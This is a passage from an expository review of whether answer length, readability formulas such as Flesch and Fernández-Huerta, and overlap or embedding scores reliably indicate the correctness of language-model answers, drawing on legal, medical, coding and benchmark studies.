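Another problem with the correlation across single answers is that it mixes different kinds of question. Answers to the open questions averaged 308 words and a correctness of 0.475, while answers to the semi-open ones averaged 91 words and 0.364. Pooling the two kinds makes longer answers look better even if length makes no difference to correctness on any particular question. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) gives the extreme example of an imaginary metric that ignores the answer and rates only how easy the question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with quality, but it would be useless for comparing systems because it would give them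 all the same score.

The researchers also kept the answers fairly short, asking for three to five sentences on semi-open questions, so the study can't show what happens when a model has no length limit. They didn't ask the same model for both a short and a long answer to the same question, which would have tested whether the extra words themselves help.

### Dense prose and correct prose

Manrique and colleagues also scored every answer with five readability formulas for Spanish. According to *The Text Complexity Library*, by López-Anguita, Collado-Montañez and Montejo-Ráez, all five use syllables or letters per word, and all but one also use sentence length.

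Models with denser prose seemed more correct at first. But readability formulas depend heavily on sentence length, and the researchers suspected that answer length was again responsible. They calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of each measure that length can predict and compares what is left. The result was −0.31 (negative because higher scores mean easier text), with a p-value of 0.27. This is not reliable evidence of a link, though fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest one.

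The average model scored 40.3 on the Fernández-Huerta formula, a Spanish adaptation of Flesch's, which the researchers call ordinary. *Analysis of the Readability of Questionnaires on Symptoms of Pelvic Floor Dysfunctions* (Checa-Moreno, Díaz-Mohedo and Suárez-Serrano, 2021) reproduces the formula's scale, on which 60 to 70 is normal and 30 to 50 is "difficult". The experts' reference answers averaged 45.2, so they also count as "difficult", and legal prose in general probably scores low. The same paper notes that Fernández Huerta never explained how he validated the scale, so the labels don't deserve much weight.

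On the simplest semi-open questions, the experts' answers scored 52.5 for readability and the models' scored 42.8, while on the most complex ones they were nearly equal, at 37.7 and 37.4. The experts wrote more plainly on simpler questions, and the models changed their style much less. A readability formula can measure that difference, but it can't measure whether an answer is right.

### How far people agreed with the judges

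These results depend on whether the correctness score is reliable, so the researchers checked it in two steps. First, a different judge, GPT-5.4, graded answers to the 350-question subset with a rubric. Then a legal expert, with two students who looked up every cited law, scored 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name.

The legal team and the rubric judge ranked the fifteen models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.88. Their scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were within one point of each other on 83 percent of the answers. The judge scored about half a point lower on average, 2.32 compared with the legal team's 2.85. This gap had a large effect on how many answers were considered useful to a practising lawyer, which was 8.8 percent for the judge and 41.8 percent for the legal team. So the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any estimate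 of their absolute quality.

The legal team checked the rubric judge, not the Ragas score used in the correlations. The two scores rank the models almost identically (0.97), but their correlation across single answers is only 0.56, so at least one of them must be fairly noisy for single answers. Noise in the correctness score would weaken its correlation with every other measure, so the true correlations of a single answer's correctness with its length and relevancy may be somewhat stronger than the measured 0.21 and 0.08.

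Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, were also among the models being scored. Compared with the legal team, GPT-5.4 was harsher on its own answers than on other models' answers, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. The legal team's check did not cover GLM 5.2, one of the two Ragas judges, but GLM 5.2 ranked fifth on correctness and fourth on multiple choice, which at least gives no hint of favouritism.

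The human sample was small, at about 21 answers per model, so it can separate strong models from weak ones but not models of similar quality. The researchers' significance tests on the Ragas scores support a similar conclusion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share the lead, Nova Lite is last, and most of the models in between are too close to separate.

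## Does writing more make an answer more correct?

The Colombian benchmark left open whether the extra words in longer answers made them more correct or better models just write more.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how misleading such a correlation can be. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works out before it answers. The same six configurations then graded every answer.

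On a typical question, longer answers scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. Yet Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and earned almost the same share of full marks (0.875 versus 0.868).

An invented example shows how both findings can be true at once.

| | Terse writer | Wordy writer | Which answer scores higher |
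|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 100 characters, 0.70 | 500 characters, 0.80 | The longer |
| Question 2 | 100 characters, 0.70 | 500 characters, 0.80 | The longer |
| Question 3 | 300 characters, 0.90 | 200 characters, 0.70 | The longer |
| Average | 167 characters, 0.77 | 400 characters, 0.77 | Tie |

The longer answer wins on every question, but the two writers tie, even though the wordy writer's answers are 2.4 times as long on average. The terse writer wrote more on question 3 because it had more to say, and that answer was its highest-scoring.

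Lin explains the real results similarly. Among answers to the same question, those that cover more of the rubric are usually both longer and better, but differences in length between writers mostly reflect style. Lin calls this an instance of Simpson's paradox because the pattern within questions disappears across writers.

Still, the tie doesn't prove that length is useless. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in much more than length. If Sonnet 5 knew less about these subjects, longer answers may have helped it tie. Language models also did all the grading, and no humans checked it. A better test would vary the length while keeping the model and question the same.

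### An experiment with brief answers

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) first tested 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Larger models usually do better, but on 115 of the problems (7.7 percent), small models with up to 10 billion parameters beat large models with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that writing at length caused the large models' mistakes.

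Three small and four large models then answered those 115 problems again, both with the usual prompt and with an instruction to be brief. That instruction limited answers to 50 words for maths problems, and to a letter plus one sentence for multiple choice. With it, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78.

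The results varied by benchmark. A negative number in the table means that the large models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt | What the brief prompt added besides a length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 | A request for a letter |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 | A request for a letter |
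| MMLU-STEM (science and maths, multiple choice) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 | A request for a letter |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 | A request for only the essential steps |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 | Permission to give a reason |

Hakim concludes that wordiness causes the large models' errors and hides their real ability. The experiment doesn't establish this, mainly because Hakim chose the problems on which large models had done badly.

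If a model gets a certain kind of problem right half the time, depending on small details of the prompt, then rewording the prompt in any way will correct about half of its wrong answers. A researcher who retests only the problems the model got wrong will see a gain of about 50 points that has nothing to do with length. Repeating the usual prompt can't reveal this effect, because Hakim's models always picked the most likely next token and so should repeat their mistakes. Hakim did not try the brief prompt on randomly chosen problems, or a reworded prompt without a length limit.

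The two reversals also rest on very few problems. With 13 problems from GSM8K, each one is worth 7.7 points, so the large models' final lead there is one problem. Their lead on MMLU-STEM is fewer than two problems.

Answer format is another difficulty. The usual multiple-choice prompt has no instruction to answer with a letter, but the scoring program marks an answer wrong if it can't find a letter. A large model that explained the right answer in a paragraph could therefore get no credit until it was given the brief prompt, which includes that instruction. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program had read 98.5 percent of them correctly. But any failures would tend to be concentrated in the 115 selected problems, because the program counts unreadable answers as wrong.

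BoolQ fits this explanation, because its usual prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap there. Hakim instead suggests that elaboration is useful on BoolQ because its questions require a model to combine several sentences of a passage. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the largest improvements came on multiple-choice questions. The format can't explain the result on GSM8K, where neither prompt asked for a particular form of answer, so brevity itself may have helped on some of those 13 problems.

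Length explains little about the failures. On the selected problems, the large models wrote slightly fewer reasoning steps per response than the small ones (9.1 versus 10.5), though they used more tokens (202 versus 127). If wordiness caused the failures, responses should also be longer on the selected problems than on the others. That difference was statistically significant only on BoolQ (121 versus 104 tokens), where the brief prompt didn't help. Length did not differ reliably on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where the brief prompt helped a lot.

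*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on the same five benchmarks, without selecting problems that large models had failed. Each model answered 11,465 questions, first with step-by-step reasoning in full sentences and then in increasingly clipped styles. Accuracy on multiple-choice and yes/no questions mostly held up.

Some models' scores rose partly because the scoring program could read more of their answers. One small model, Gemma-4-E4B, scored 35.3 points higher on MMLU-STEM when it dropped words like "the" and "of". The share of its answers that the program could read rose from 49 to 88 percent, which is enough to account for the whole gain.

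This doesn't rule out an effect like the one Hakim describes. A gain of 26 points on 7.7 percent of the problems would raise the overall score by only two points, which other effects of the clipped style could easily hide.

### Padding and step-by-step working

Telling a model to be brief can remove both filler and useful reasoning, and removing one may have the opposite effect on accuracy from removing the other. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) tries to separate the two in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It compares three kinds of model, each at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The concise model averages about 30 to 40 tokens per answer. A wordier model averages just under 60 but doesn't reason step by step. The third, Qwen3.5, reasons step by step and averages 169 tokens at the smaller size and 1,284 at the larger.

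The wordier model without reasoning didn't beat the concise model in any of the eight skill groups at either size. At the smaller size, Qwen3.5 beat the concise model by at least two points in four groups, with its biggest lead in maths (17.1 points). At the larger size, it did so only in reading text and documents, while the concise model won four groups.

These results suggest that extra length can help when it contains working, but not when it is padding. But the models' training data also differed. DatologyAI, the company that ran the study, trained the concise model on data it had curated, while the wordier one was trained on the uncurated version. When the researchers compared the two at equal answer length, across three model sizes, the concise model was still about 17.6 points more accurate. So the wordier model's poor results come mostly from its training data. They show that 15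 to 30 extra tokens don't make up for a worse model, but those tokens might still help a better one.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) isolates the effect of wording more carefully, though it studies written-out reasoning, not finished answers. Longer reasoning from one small model, Qwen3-4B, was less often correct (correlation −0.25). Most of this correlation comes from difficulty, not from too much reasoning causing mistakes, because harder attempts tend to be both longer and more often wrong.

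The researchers therefore compared reasoning that followed the same plan and differed only in its level of detail. The relationship between length and accuracy almost vanished. Length still helped in two cases, which depended on the models' post-training. Even then, the benefit came from what the extra tokens did, and restating or elaborating a step never distinguished the better attempt from the worse one.

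### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning in a separate stage, often hidden from the user, before they write the answer, so the lengths of the reasoning and the answer can change independently. In Lin's study, more reasoning effort raised Luna's average score from 0.790 to 0.934, but its answers stayed close to 230 characters, so their length didn't reflect the improvement. Extra effort didn't improve Sonnet 5's score on the same questions.

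Total output tokens, which normally include hidden reasoning, are a poor way to compare different models. *GardenBench* (2026), a small daily test of current models, reports that Command A+ used over 10,000 output tokens on average but was only 47 percent accurate. Claude Fable 5 was about as accurate as Kimi K2 with less than a third of the tokens. Because these figures compare different models, they can't show whether extra tokens would make any one model more accurate.

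In spring 2026, Anthropic reduced both kinds of length in Claude Code, its programming assistant. In March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change a month later, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

In April, Anthropic limited visible text instead. It instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (steps in which it runs a command or reads a file) and no more than 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests then showed that the limits lowered two models' scores by 3 percent on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

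That is a small drop on one evaluation, but it came from removing a single instruction and retesting, so differences between models can't explain it. One possible reason is that a programming assistant reads its own earlier notes as it works, so a limit on visible text could also restrict its reasoning.

### What short answers leave out

Some questions need a longer answer because they contain a false claim. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, some taken from satirical websites and ironic forum posts. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. The right response is to reject the story, but a model told to answer in a few words may just name a country.

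The researchers gave each model either neutral instructions or instructions to be brief, using several wordings so that the result would not depend on a single phrase. Eleven of the 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief, with a drop of up to 20 percent.

This is good evidence that a request for brevity can cause factual errors, because the researchers changed only the instructions. But it applies mainly to questions that invite a false answer, since correcting a false premise takes more words than stating a simple fact like the boiling point of water. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle the same instruction better.

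How an answer is shortened also matters. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that encourages a model to stop early but first checks whether the answer is structurally complete. Across three open models and 330 questions, average quality fell only from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. When the researchers cut answers off at the same length without this check, quality fell to 6.46. Word count can't distinguish these two sets of shortened answers. But the scores measure overall quality, so some of the loss from cutting may come from unfinished explanations rather than false claims.

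### What long answers get wrong

Asking a model for a longer answer can also make the answer less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, accuracy fell slightly. On 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, the share of correct claims fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

That small drop still means many more errors. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the 500-word answer makes five times as many claims as the 100-word answer. Each is about 1.6 times as likely to be false, so the longer answer contains about eight times as many false claims. A reader who wants an overview may accept that, but someone copying dates into a legal document probably shouldn't.

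For example, in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In a 200-word version, it said he was promoted in 2009, which the researchers' fact-checking program flagged as wrong.

That program agreed with human annotators on 89.3 percent of claims, so its error rate is larger than the differences it measured between short and long answers. The downward trend is still believable if the program makes mistakes at a similar rate at every length, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which longer descriptions did not contain more invented details.

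Longer answers can also stray from the documents a model has to rely on. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model answered 50 questions from supplied texts in one short sentence, at a normal length or in detail. The short answers scored higher on faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. After a statistical correction for length, the detailed answers scored higher.

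The paper attributes the short answers' advantage to their having fewer claims for the judge to reject, but this can't fully explain it, because faithfulness is the share of claims that the documents support. If the documents support nine out of ten claims, the expected score is 0.9 whether an answer makes two claims or twenty. The extra claims in the detailed answers must therefore have had less support, and the paper does describe unsupported elaboration in the detailed answers to one set of questions. The corrected result is also uncertain, because the prompts deliberately produced different lengths and there may have been few short and detailed answers of similar length to compare.

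### Questions and scores that favour length

A longer answer rarely helps when a question has one short answer and the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. Adeyemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was as accurate on ARC-Easy with terse answers as with full explanations, and the terse answers cost about a third as much. Length helps more when the score rewards coverage or the question has several parts.

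The vision-language study gives a clear example of the first case. One of its image-caption tests measures a form of recall (whether a caption mentions certain objects), and another measures precision (whether the caption's claims are right). At the smaller size, the step-by-step model scored higher than the concise one on recall (0.803 to 0.672) but lower on precision (0.799 to 0.901). The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Averaging the two tests would hide both effects.

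A model can also get the highest F1 score mainly through recall, by covering more of the expected facts. On LongFact, one of the question sets used by Jafari and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest precision but the best F1, because it had the highest recall. On another set, LongForm, GPT-4o-mini had the highest precision, but Llama-3.1-70B had a higher F1 because its recall was higher.

Questions with several parts need longer answers, but each part may be less accurate. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked their small models for five facts, accuracy fell from each fact to the next. Padding was probably not the main reason, because the models were told to give only the facts requested. A typical answer contained about two correct facts and three wrong ones. The first fact was right about half the time, so the full answer contained, on average, about four times as many correct facts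 as the first fact alone, and six times as many errors.

The later questions may have been harder, which could explain part of the decline. But almost all the models did better on separate questions, so a user who needs all five facts from a model this size would probably get better answers by asking for them one at a time.

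## Do readability scores show whether an answer is good?

Ease of reading can be part of an answer's quality, while word count is at best a sign of it. An accurate answer about when to stop taking a blood thinner fails if the patient can't follow it. An explanation of photosynthesis also fails if the ten-year-old who asked for it can't understand it. The American Medical Association and the US health department recommend a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level for patient materials, which Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, equates to a Flesch Reading Ease of about 60 to 80.

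The right level of complexity depends on the reader, so an easier answer isn't always better. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people, mostly students and researchers, a chatbot with a slider for the complexity of its answers. Thirteen liked the flexibility. When using an ordinary chatbot, seven of the 16 typed out the level they wanted.

### Do the formulas measure ease of reading?

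In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how easy 60 summaries were to read. The summaries covered ten scientific papers, and some were written by experts and others by GPT-3. The researchers also asked five language models to rate the summaries, and the best-performing prompt included an instruction not to use readability formulas.

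| Scorer | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The other four formulas scored between −0.06 and 0.21. Flesch-Kincaid, the most popular formula in the research that Cachola and colleagues surveyed, was among the weaker ones.

These figures are rough because they come from only 60 summaries. The 95 percent interval for Flesch-Kincaid is about −0.1 to 0.4, by a standard approximation. The test may also be hard for the formulas because all the texts were summaries of science for adults. A formula that can distinguish a children's story from a contract may fail to distinguish two such summaries. The raters also judged how easy a text felt, while the Navy researchers behind the Flesch-Kincaid grade had tested whether readers could fill in missing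 words.

Still, some of the formula's mistakes are too large to explain this way. Cachola and colleagues applied it to ten collections of scientific summaries. It ranked abstracts of computer science papers as the second easiest, at grade 11.5, behind only a collection written for children. It rated press releases for journalists as harder, at grade 14.9. But the best of the language models gave the computer science abstracts 1.3 out of 5, the lowest rating of any collection.

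Two of their examples suggest why. A children's text about making power from artificial cottonwood leaves scored at grade 16.5, probably because of words like "electricity", which has five syllables but is familiar to most children. A medical abstract about "GCDC" levels in jaundice patients scored at grade 10. The abstract spells out the acronym as "glycochenodeoxycholic acid" without explaining it, but the formula counts "GCDC" as a short word.

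### Reading grade and medical accuracy

Even a perfect measure of reading ease would not necessarily show whether an answer is true. Several recent health studies scored the same chatbot answers for both reading ease and accuracy. *Comparative Evaluation of Responses from ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4* covers questions about problems during root canal treatment.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
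|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 5) | 4.56 | 3.64 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade (lower is easier) | 11.8 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 25.8 | 32.1 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
| SMOG grade (lower is easier) | 13.2 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 14.4 |

A dentist choosing the chatbot with the lowest Flesch-Kincaid grade would have picked ChatGPT-5, which was also the most accurate, but one choosing by Reading Ease would have picked Gemini, which came third on accuracy. Claude ranks as the second easiest to read by SMOG, which counts words of three or more syllables, but as the hardest by both Flesch formulas.

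Chatbots that wrote easier-to-read answers were also more accurate in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Each chatbot gave 11 responses. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity wrote at about grades 8 and 9 and made no inaccurate or misleading statements. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote at about grade 11, and each made at least one such statement in four of its responses. The difference between none of 22 responses and eight of 22 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the chatbots differ in many ways besides style, so the result doesn't show that a given chatbot's harder-to-read answers are more likely to be wrong.

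*Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* found the reverse pattern in six models on macular degeneration, an eye disease. Grok 4 had the highest reliability score and some of the hardest-to-read prose. The reliability score came from DISCERN, a questionnaire that covers matters such as whether a text names its sources and explains the treatment options, but does not check its facts.

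Comparisons between versions of one product are rarer. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* cites earlier research on back pain in which ChatGPT 4.0 scored higher than version 3.5 on quality and reliability, but both produced text above the reading level recommended for patients. ChatGPT-5.4's answers were still at grades 9 to 13, and their DISCERN scores were "fair", at 43 to 45 out of 80. Quality and reading level seem to have changed independently, although the studies did not ask all three versions the same questions.

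In an audit, Scherr put the same questions to three OpenAI models, generating 1,320 simulated health conversations on 11 topics, such as sleep and diabetes. Half the questions mentioned a social media influencer.

| Model | Access | Average words | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free until February 2026 | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid | 423 | 42.8 |

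The newer models wrote longer answers, which the readability formula rated as easier to read. The paid model's answers were 39 percent longer than the free GPT-5.2 model's but scored only one point easier.

Scherr also measured emotional tone and ran an automatic test for signs of bias, but did not check whether the advice was correct. The 196-word difference between the paid model and GPT-4o could consist of useful advice, padding or mistakes. The audit therefore can't show whether paying users got more or less accurate health information.

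The responses in Scherr's data had an average score of 37, so most were well short of the recommended range of 60 to 80. Scherr writes that none met the recommended reading level, but that can't be quite right, because the highest score was 70.2.

### What the software counts

Part of the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models may come from web addresses. Scherr's instructions required each response to recommend three websites. If the responses printed the addresses and the software counted each as one word of eight syllables, the addresses would lower Reading Ease by about 7 points in a 227-word answer but only 4 in a 423-word answer. GPT-4o would then lose 3 more points than the paid model for a reason unrelated to its prose.

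The full stops inside an address can cause a second error, because Scherr's sentence count split the text at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. That rule also counts "Take 2.5 mg" as two sentences, and the extra sentences make a text look easier to read. Headings and bullet points without full stops have the opposite effect, so a model that starts using more of them can get a worse score even when readers find its answer easier to scan.

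The two Flesch formulas can also disagree about which model is easier to read, because they weight their shared inputs differently. Relative to syllables, the grade formula gives sentence length almost three times as much weight as Reading Ease does. With two equations and two unknowns, it is possible to work backwards from the average scores in the root canal study:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
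|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 8.6 | 17.7 |
| Syllables per word | 2.04 | 1.85 |

ChatGPT-5 used longer words but much shorter sentences, so it scored better on the grade formula, which gives more weight to sentence length. Its sentences averaged 8.6 words, which is very short for medical prose. The software may have counted many brief list items as sentences, in which case ChatGPT-5's lead comes partly from its formatting.

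Readability formulas can give different grades to the same model's answers. In *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, which covers postpartum depression, ChatGPT-5's answers had an average grade of 11.3 on SMOG, which suits a high school student, and 15.9 on the Automated Readability Index, which suits a university student near graduation.

*ChatGPT for diabetes education* warns that four common readability formulas, including both of Flesch's, are valid only for English, so its readability results don't apply to answers in Hindi. Spanish has its own versions, but a team comparing a model's answers across languages can't put the grades on one scale without evidence that a grade means the same thing in each language.

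### Asking for an easier or harder answer

If readability scores tracked quality, changing the reading level of an answer should change how good it is. Several studies have tried this.

After their slider study, Panigrahi and August tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning). They gave each model 98 scientific questions with expert-written reports that answered them, and asked it to rewrite each report for five levels of reader, from college student to senior researcher.

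The researchers chose three measures that the slider users had associated with complexity. Jargon was the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Information was the number of separate facts GPT-4.1 extracted. Length was the number of characters. A model succeeded on a question if the measure rose at each of the four steps between levels.

| Measure | Weakest model | Strongest model |
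|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 5% of questions | 46% |
| Information | 14% | 43% |
| Length | 77% | 100% |
| All three | 0% | 17% |

Flesch scores were also inconsistent and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, whereas length almost always changed as intended. A developer who checked only word counts would conclude that the slider worked, but users would find neighbouring levels much the same, as several did in the first study.

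The models did better than these percentages may suggest. Panigrahi and August describe one result of 51 percent as close to chance, but five versions in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 tries, so the models clearly had some control over jargon and information. They did worst on fine distinctions. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for a junior PhD student than for a college student on 95 percent of questions, but more for a senior researcher than for a postdoctoral researcher on only 28 percent.

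A longer answer isn't necessarily harder, and sometimes the longer version was simpler. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" at level 3 but explained the idea in more words at level 4. The level 4 version was longer but had less jargon and less information. Teachers often simplify ideas this way too.

Unlike that study, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) checked whether answers were correct. The researchers collected 400 questions about eye problems from YouTube comments and sorted them into three levels by Flesch score. Four models answered each question with no instruction about reading level, and again after a program had calculated the question's level and added an instruction to match it. Language models judged the answers against references that an ophthalmologist had approved.

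| Model | Match with question's level, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Completeness (out of 3), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.25 → 0.90 | 100% → 99.75% | 2.91 → 2.80 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.22 → 0.94 | 98.75% → 98.25% | 2.91 → 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 → 0.69 | 97% → 95.75% | 2.95 → 2.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.16 → 0.88 | 90% → 85.5% | 2.76 → 2.63 |

The match is a kappa score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose sharply in all four models, while accuracy barely changed in the three strongest. This is good evidence that a capable model can change the reading level of its answers without getting the facts wrong. None of the accuracy drops in the table is statistically significant, but the accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, fell significantly, to 83.75 percent, with a different prompt that made it work out the Flesch score itself.

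Completeness fell in every model. The accuracy column doesn't measure this loss, because an answer could leave things out and still count as accurate. *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions* points to a similar risk with uncommon retinal diseases. Experts rated leaflets written at a seventh-grade level as no less accurate or complete than leaflets with no set reading level. But the omission they listed most often in the seventh-grade versions was long-term monitoring, which a patient with a lasting eye disease needs to know about.

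The formula also makes the method of Bulla and colleagues unreliable for unpunctuated comments, which are common and which they kept exactly as posted. If someone writes 100 simple words, averaging 1.3 syllables, without a full stop, the formula counts one sentence and gives a Reading Ease of about −5, harder than most academic prose. Divided into ten sentences, the same words score 87, which is easy. The first version would lead the program to request a university-level answer for someone who may just have been typing on a phone. In the study, 26 of the 400 questions scored below zero.

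Models have become much better at hitting a target score. In *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (2023), Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales asked ChatGPT to rewrite passages for eight bands of Flesch scores. It landed in the right band 23 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if it had returned every passage unchanged. Bigger changes in reading level lowered the BERTScore between the original and the rewrite. Some meaning may have been lost, but BERTScore also depends on wording, which has to change when a text becomes much easier or harder.

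### Neat code that does the wrong thing

Computer code allows a stricter test because software can check what a program does. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) scrambled 170 programs in four ways that make code hard to read but don't change its results. They trained three models to restore the originals, then scored the output on how readable it was and whether it behaved like the original.

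The readability score, out of 100, was higher for code with meaningful names, simple structure and comments. The behaviour score used KLEE, an analysis tool that explored the possible paths through the original and restored programs and generated test cases for each program. This score was higher when the numbers of test cases for the two programs were closer. The table averages the published results over the four kinds of scrambling, for models that were also trained on KLEE's analysis.

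| Model | Readability | Preserved behaviour | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 59.8 | 40.7 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 81.3 | 89% |
| Codestral | 52.0 | 57.3 | 84% |

Ministral wrote the most readable code by this measure, but half of it did not compile. GPT-4.1-mini scored two points lower on readability but twice as high on behaviour.

The two-point gap shows that a readability score can fail to reflect a very large difference in whether code works. The gap is small compared with the variation between programs, so it doesn't show that readable code tends to be worse. The behaviour score is imperfect too, since two programs can produce the same number of test cases and still do different things. But Ministral also came last on compilation, which doesn't depend on that score.

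### Text that only a model can read easily

Text can also keep its content when it is very hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress documents for another model and ignore human readers. The compressed texts mixed abbreviations, emoji, logical symbols and words from several languages.

Compressing ten long texts raised their average Dale-Chall score (higher means harder) from 10.3 to 16.7 and their share of "difficult" words from 36 to 80 percent. University students answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly from the compressed texts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

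A test with three questions on each of ten texts is small, and an English readability formula is of little use for emoji and Chinese characters. A larger test by Zhu and colleagues, with 214 questions, better shows how much content survived. Gemini answered 97 percent correctly from the original texts, 93 percent from versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and 88 percent from versions it had compressed itself. Some information was lost or became harder to recover, but far less than one would expect from the readability scores.

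Ordinary summaries have a milder form of the same problem. Zhu and colleagues also had Gemini summarise the ten texts in normal prose for human readers, and these summaries scored 13.5 on the Dale-Chall formula, three points harder than the originals. A summary keeps the names and specific terms but drops many of the common words around them, so it can score as harder even when it saves the reader time.

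## Are overlap and similarity scores safer than length?

Word counts and readability formulas ignore meaning, so many researchers instead compare answers with an expert's reference answer, using overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE or embedding scores such as BERTScore. Both kinds can fail on very simple cases, and many of these scores also depend on length.

### A wrong copy and a right paraphrase

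Suppose the reference answer is "Adults should not take this drug with alcohol."

| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults should take this drug with alcohol." | 0.93 | No |
| "Avoid drinking while on the medication." | 0 | Yes |

ROUGE-L F1 is twice the number of words that two texts share in the same order, divided by their combined word count. The dangerous answer drops one of the reference's eight words, so it gets 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.93. The safe answer shares no words with the reference, so it gets 0.

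Researchers often use a threshold on such scores to decide whether an answer is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3. That rule accepts the dangerous copy and rejects the safe paraphrase. A different threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the copy.

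With real answers, too, an overlap score can pass a wrong answer and fail a correct one. One test question asks how many episodes a television season had. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes. Another asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. A correct twelve-word sentence ending in "1813" scores only 0.15 against the reference "1813", so it fails.

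If an answer of $n$ words contains the whole of an $m$-word reference, its score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2m}{n+m}$$

With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes at five words (0.33) and fails at six (0.29). The threshold works as a length limit.

Embedding scores handle paraphrase better than overlap scores but often miss negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test in which BERTScore and a similar measure stayed high for 20 sentences paired with their negations. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), sentence pairs that differed by a negation or an opposite word had a higher average similarity than pairs that experts rated as nearly the same in meaning. This held for every embedding model tested, though the sample was too small for a significance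 test.

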